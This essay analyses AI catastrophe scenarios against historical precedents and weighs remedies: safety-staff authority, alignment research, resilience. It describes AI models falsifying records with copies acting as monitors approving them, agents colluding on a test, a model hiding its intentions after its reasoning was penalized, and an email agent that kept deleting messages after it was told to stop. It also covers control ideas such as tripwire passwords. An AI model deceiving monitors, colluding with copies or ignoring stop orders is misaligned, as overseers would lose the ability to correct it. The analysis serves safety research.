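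Without step 5, this would be military escalation with careless oversight. An honest check of the records could expose the agent's errors in time, or at least let any survivors learn what caused the disaster. With step 5, the answer to the fourth question becomes no, and the answer to the third gets worse, because investigators would rely on records that the model had falsified and its own copies had approved.

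Most of the uncertainty also comes from the new step, step 5. If each of the six familiar steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, all six together have about a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). The whole chain then has about a 0.26 percent chance if step 5 has a 1 percent chance, and about a 13 percent chance if step 5 has a 50 percent chance. More research on Challenger would barely narrow that range.

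Barak gives a reason to put step 5 near the low end. He says today's models show "bounded misalignment," meaning that when a model fails at a task, it still does something related, such as taking a forbidden shortcut. A model told to do a job and a copy told to check it should therefore not work together toward some unrelated goal. If he is right, the copies in step 5 would probably report at least some of the errors.

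The Hugging Face attack is partial evidence against this. Some of the agents risked their own results to help the others, even though they had separate tasks. But they were all taking the same test, and nobody had told any of them to monitor the others, so the incident does not show whether a copy assigned to monitor them would have joined in. An experiment could test this by giving one copy a reason to hide its mistakes and asking a second copy to find them.

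### How specific does a precedent have to be?

An obvious weakness of this sorting is that almost any event has a precedent if one describes it loosely enough. People have compared an AI takeover to Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, to the Praetorian Guard's murder of a Roman emperor it was supposed to protect and its auction of the throne in AD 193, and to a tumor that diverts the body's blood supply and evades its immune system. All three fit the description "a small force gains control of something much larger," but that description is loose enough to also fit a new manager who reorganizes a company.

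A very narrow description creates the opposite problem. Nobody before 1986 had lost a space shuttle because of a cold O-ring, so described that narrowly, even Challenger had no precedent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and how common or familiar it seems depends on which one you choose.

In the table, a past case therefore counts as a precedent for a step only if a similar kind of actor produced a similar effect by the same means. The case must also be specific enough to show what stopped the harm, or could have stopped it, so that we can check whether the same remedy would work against AI.

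By this standard, the Praetorian Guard is a precedent for one step of an AI takeover. The emperor depended on a single armed force close to him, which gave that force power over him, and in 193 the guards openly sold the throne. Later that year a rival force removed them, when Septimius Severus marched on Rome with his own legions and dismissed the entire Guard. A government that depends on one company's AI could similarly keep another company's model ready as a rival. But because the guards acted openly, they are no precedent for copies of a model that share a hidden aim.

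The other two comparisons are less useful. The Incas did not create or train the Spaniards, so we cannot learn from their defeat which tests or training methods would have changed the invaders' aims. A tumor has no employer or instructions, and a surgeon's remedies have no clear equivalent in an organization.

Some of Chin's precedents also fit better than others. The anthrax letters of 2001 match the cause of a biological attack well, since the attacker was an expert with access to advanced equipment. But they killed five people, and Chin defines a catastrophe as something like several million deaths. Stuxnet, the computer worm that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, is a good precedent for the cause of an attack on infrastructure. Chin pairs the flash crash with gradual loss of control, for which it is a poor precedent. Automated trading did spread over several years,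 but prices recovered within half an hour and no one lost the power to change the rules.

As with Challenger and the 737 MAX, even a good precedent shows how something can happen, not how often it does.

Under a looser standard, takeover by scheming agents and seizure of power would both get a yes for their cause, because spies and ordinary coups would count as precedents. Gradual disempowerment might too, if the English aristocrats who lost power to industrialists count. Under a stricter standard, organizational accident could lose its yes, because models are much harder to inspect than O-rings. The last column would stay the same under either standard, because its answers depend on how a system responds to correction rather than on what it resembles.

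## What the sorting implies for priorities

People who disagree about what would cause an AI catastrophe also disagree about what to do first. Those who expect a failure like the Challenger disaster want safety staff to have the power to stop a release, while those who expect a scheming model doubt that the staff would know when to use that power. Their proposals compete for the same money, researchers and political attention.

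### What each view would do first

Barkett and colleagues would first give safety staff the authority to halt a release. These staff would report outside the chain of managers who have to ship the product, and those managers couldn't overrule them. A company would need new evidence of safety before it gave a model to more users. Before each release, staff would imagine that the model had failed badly and write down the decisions that could have caused the failure. Barkett and colleagues doubt that extra rules would do much unless safety staff are independent, because NASA's safety standards drifted while its people were following the rules.

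They take two more ideas from aviation. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects anonymous reports of mistakes so that others can learn from them without anyone being punished. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of both the regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. An AI investigator with similar independence could have examined how OpenAI handled its early warnings in 2026, which the outside investigators agreed to leave out.

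The main drawback is delay. Safety staff with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop a good one, and their company may lose customers to a less careful rival. Investigators also arrive only after the damage is done. Barkett and colleagues concede that a large enough AI failure might leave no way to recover, or no clear record to learn from.

Kulveit and colleagues would start addressing gradual disempowerment by measuring how much influence people still have. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from that of labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws have become. They also call for research on "ecosystem alignment," meaning how to keep a whole society of people, companies and AI systems serving human interests. In the meantime, governments could tax AI revenue, require human oversight of critical decisions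 and limit what AI systems may own.

These limits would reduce the wealth AI could create, and the larger the reduction, the more companies would gain by evading them. A country that adopted them alone could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Companies could also game the measurements, as English hospitals gamed their targets.

In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours sees no convincing proposal yet for preventing this kind of disempowerment. In its profile of the problem, it recommends more research first and acknowledges that well-aligned AI might help people solve it anyway.

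People who fear misaligned agents want more alignment research and a slower pace. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists many of their technical proposals. In one, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so a person can judge an answer they could not have worked out alone. In another, developers leave fake passwords in an agent's workspace, and any attempt to use one shuts the agent down. No single method has to be perfect if several work together. The reason for putting this research first is that an independent safety team can only act on what it can see, and a deceptive model would try to look safe.

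Some of this work can backfire. When OpenAI penalized a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model kept misbehaving but hid its intentions better.

A slower pace delays the benefits of more capable models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that has to divide its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. It counts the services that customers lose when safety research delays a more capable model, a loss that arguments about speed and safety can easily leave out. 80,000 Hours estimates that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is worth about 80 million lives. By that estimate, if a year's delay postponed medical advances that would have saved a million people, it would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.0125 points. This favors delay if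 the risk is real and the extra time reduces it, but people dispute both.

Barak thinks the most persuasive argument for a pause is that it would let safety research catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time well, since governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change. A pause might also keep today's leading companies ahead, much as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty favored countries that had already tested weapons. Companies that could not train new models might race to sign up customers before the pause ended. Checking compliance would be hard because a company could disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Barak still thinks a verified pause should be one of the options.

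Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first. They recommend protecting the free press and fair labor markets, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems and giving defenders good AI tools. They call many of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI turns out. They don't think anyone can calculate which catastrophe is most likely, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to work from.

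They also think governments know how to stop companies from competing by cutting safety. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines did this until regulation made them bear more of the cost of accidents. But those industries had many accidents before they were regulated, and relying on resilience also means accepting some failures. It works only if enough of society survives each failure to repair the damage.

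Resilience also requires spending in many places at once. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting critical services from cyberattacks, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The company is offering AI tools, training and technical help. Hospitals and utilities will still have to install security fixes, which many British hospitals had not done before the WannaCry attack.

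### Familiar, neglected and important are different things

80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them. A danger's familiarity affects the last two in opposite directions.

When a failure has a familiar cause, someone has usually already tried to remedy it. People know how to set up a confidential reporting system or an accident board, and they know from NASA how such reforms decay. Organizational failures are therefore easier to address than scheming by an AI, because nobody has ever had to align a machine more capable than its makers.

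But familiar problems also attract existing institutions. If regulators, insurers and courts are already working on a danger, one more person may add little, which could be a reason to work on something else. This argument is weak for organizational risk in AI, though people sometimes use it to dismiss that risk. The institutions that learned from Challenger and Three Mile Island supervise spacecraft and reactors, not AI companies, and the new state laws on incident reports and audits fill only part of the gap. Barkett and colleagues believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply research on normalized deviance to advanced AI development.

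Novelty mainly makes a danger more uncertain. Suppose one danger has a 2 percent chance of happening, while another is equally likely to have no chance or a 4 percent chance. Both average 2 percent, so the second danger is not more important because we know less about it. Research on the second could still be more valuable, because finding out which figure is right could change what people do.

Scale also matters a lot. The three problems that 80,000 Hours ranks highest, nearly tied, are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics. The matching scenarios in the earlier table, takeover, seizure of power and attacks with AI help, were also the three in which something resists correction. The two lists probably overlap because an opponent who adapts makes any harm harder to contain. Novelty explains little of the overlap, since people planned coups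 and biological attacks long before AI.

### How much attention each risk receives

The field is small but growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. It thinks the 1,100 figure may be an undercount because that figure includes only organizations that describe their work as AI safety.

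Attention to these risks is very uneven. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens work directly on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. It gives no count for gradual disempowerment and names just four organizations where someone might study it. Spending on alignment and control is about $1 billion a year, compared with about $10 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics. 80,000 Hours wants to recruit people into these fields, so it has a reason to stress how small they are. But even if the true number of people working on concentration of power were ten times its estimate, it would still be smaller than the number working on alignment and control.

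None of these counts has a separate category for people who study how AI companies make safety decisions, so we can't tell how neglected organizational accidents are by comparison. The counts also go out of date quickly as companies such as Anthropic move staff to safety work.

Money may soon be less scarce. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to The Next Web. If they gave away a tenth of it each year, or $37 billion, and only 5 percent of that went to alignment and control, spending on that work would nearly triple.

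But much of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies, so the people who fund independent scrutiny would lose money if that scrutiny hurt those companies. Some funders are trying to limit the conflict. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has tried to keep its AI policy funding independent by arranging for some of its investments to benefit the Against Malaria Foundation. An accident investigator would be better protected from this conflict if it were publicly funded, as the NTSB is.

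### The case for studying incompetent failures

Many stories about AI takeover assume that people defend themselves reasonably well, so the AI has to be brilliant to win. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that researchers should pay more attention to the opposite case, in which a moderately capable AI does enormous harm because people respond badly. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.)

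Its real examples are small but embarrassing. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages. It kept going after she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down. In another case at Meta, an agent posted advice without approval, and an employee who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data to staff who should not have seen it.

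The essay then describes larger hypothetical versions, none of which requires an AI that can outwit a careful opponent. A minister orders a company to switch off its safety filters because they hurt exports. A company leaves out an alignment method because it would raise costs by 2 percent. People openly help a misaligned AI because they like its goals or expect to profit. Officials play down early warnings, including deaths.

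Studying such cases could reveal easy fixes. If a company avoids a safety method only because of its cost, for example, a rule that also applies to its competitors might be enough. Studying them could also correct the assumption that people are safe until someone builds a superintelligence. One reader suggests that much of the disagreement about alignment is about competence. Pessimists often agree with optimists that some methods could work, but doubt that rushed companies would use them properly.

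Another reader objects that a less capable AI is less likely to kill everyone, because a disaster big enough to wreck chip factories and research labs might stop AI development while leaving many people alive. This is a good reason to treat most incompetent failures as severe accidents rather than extinction risks, but an accident of that size would still be worth preventing.

Whether to take these scenarios seriously is a separate question from whether to pause AI. A third reader says that people who take the scenarios seriously usually want a pause, and that people who oppose a pause tend to ignore the scenarios. But someone who thinks a pause is impossible has even more reason to look for simple precautions that tired or careless people will follow.

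### One assumption can reverse the ranking

A small calculation shows when better organizations matter more than better alignment. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a company builds a dangerously misaligned model and a 0.5 chance of a serious organizational lapse, such as ignoring an alarm. The two are independent. If a takeover requires both, its probability is

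0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

A plain accident requires a lapse and bad luck, which has a 0.1 chance, so its probability is

0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The two risks add up to 0.15. Halving the chance of a lapse halves both risks, which lowers the total by 0.075. Halving the chance of misalignment lowers it by only 0.05, because the risk of plain accidents stays the same.

Now suppose the misaligned model can defeat even a careful organization. A takeover no longer requires a lapse, so its probability rises to 0.20.

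| Change | Total risk if careful organizations always stop the model | Total risk if they never do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Halve lapses | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Halve misalignment | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In the second case, halving misalignment removes 0.10 and halving lapses removes only 0.025. The ranking reverses even though the chances of misalignment, lapses and bad luck are the same as before. The only change is whether a careful organization can stop a misaligned model.

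The truth could also lie in between. If a takeover and an accident are equally bad, then with these numbers the two remedies are equally good when a misaligned model would defeat a careful organization 25 percent of the time. If a takeover is ten times as bad, alignment is the better remedy once the model would win more than 2.5 percent of the time.

The 2026 break-ins fit the first case better, since ordinary precautions would probably have stopped those agents. Improving organizations is therefore a good first priority against agents like them. But alignment research can take years, so it would be too late to begin once careful companies start losing control. Both kinds of work make sense now, and alignment should get a larger share if models get better at hiding what they do.

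The example also leaves out costs, and its two factors are not really independent. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for going outside the bounds of their tasks, so a lapse in how the company designed and checked its training probably helped create the misalignment. If halving lapses also lowered the chance of misalignment from 0.2 to 0.15, it would remove 0.075 in the second case instead of 0.025, which is still less than halving misalignment directly would remove.

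Gradual disempowerment does not appear in the calculation because it requires neither a misaligned model nor a lapse. If its probability were 0.05, halving both lapses and misalignment would leave it at 0.05. Neither remedy would restore the leverage that workers and taxpayers lose. Making AI more trustworthy might indirectly raise the probability, since people will hand over more work to AI they can trust, or lower it if trustworthy AI advisers warned people in time.

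### Which remedies help together and which conflict

Several measures make sense on almost any view of AI risk. Barkett and colleagues propose incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, and these measures would also help anyone looking for early signs of scheming. Research on the inner workings of models would help safety staff judge a release and alignment researchers find hidden aims. Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder whether a person or an AI plans it. Barak would also give courts, legislators and journalists strong AI tools of their own.

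Other measures help against only one danger. *New 80k problem profile* notes that people often work on remedies for just one possible cause of extreme power concentration. For example, a rule against secret loyalties in military AI could help prevent a coup but would not help citizens whose government no longer needs their taxes.

Some remedies for one risk can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is safer when the user is honest, but it is also more useful to a terrorist. According to the paper, this conflict isn't inevitable. It suggests that papers on alignment methods should assess how irresponsible people might use those methods.

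No-fault reporting can also conflict with corporate liability, which 80,000 Hours lists as a way to encourage safer behavior. Employees will report fewer mistakes if lawyers can use the reports against them. American aviation protects people who report honest mistakes but still allows lawsuits against airlines after a crash, and AI companies could follow the same approach.

The conflict between central control and dispersed power is harder to settle. Having only a few developers, which governments can watch closely, helps if the main danger is a superintelligent AI or a homemade pandemic, but those developers are themselves the concern if the main danger is a small group seizing power. Narayanan and Kapoor say that relying on a few models is fragile, and compare it to the reliance on Microsoft Windows that let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

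Barak expects neither extreme to end well and wants restrictions aimed narrowly at measurable dangers. For example, a government could require strict checks on models that help design viruses without limiting who may build other models. Central control and dispersed power can also coexist in some respects. Barak was pleasantly surprised that one detailed plan for slowing AI, *AI 2040 Plan A*, included complete openness about research and wide access to AI. Letting an investigator demand records from every developer would be a fairly mild form of central power, because that authority alone would not let anyone decide who gets to use AI.

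Narayanan and Kapoor suggest cautiously dispersing power for now, including through open models, and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This approach is reasonable for competition policy or the number of regulators, which a government can revise. It works less well for open models, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. Restrictions are easier to reverse in principle, but the companies and officials who gained power from them might not give it up.
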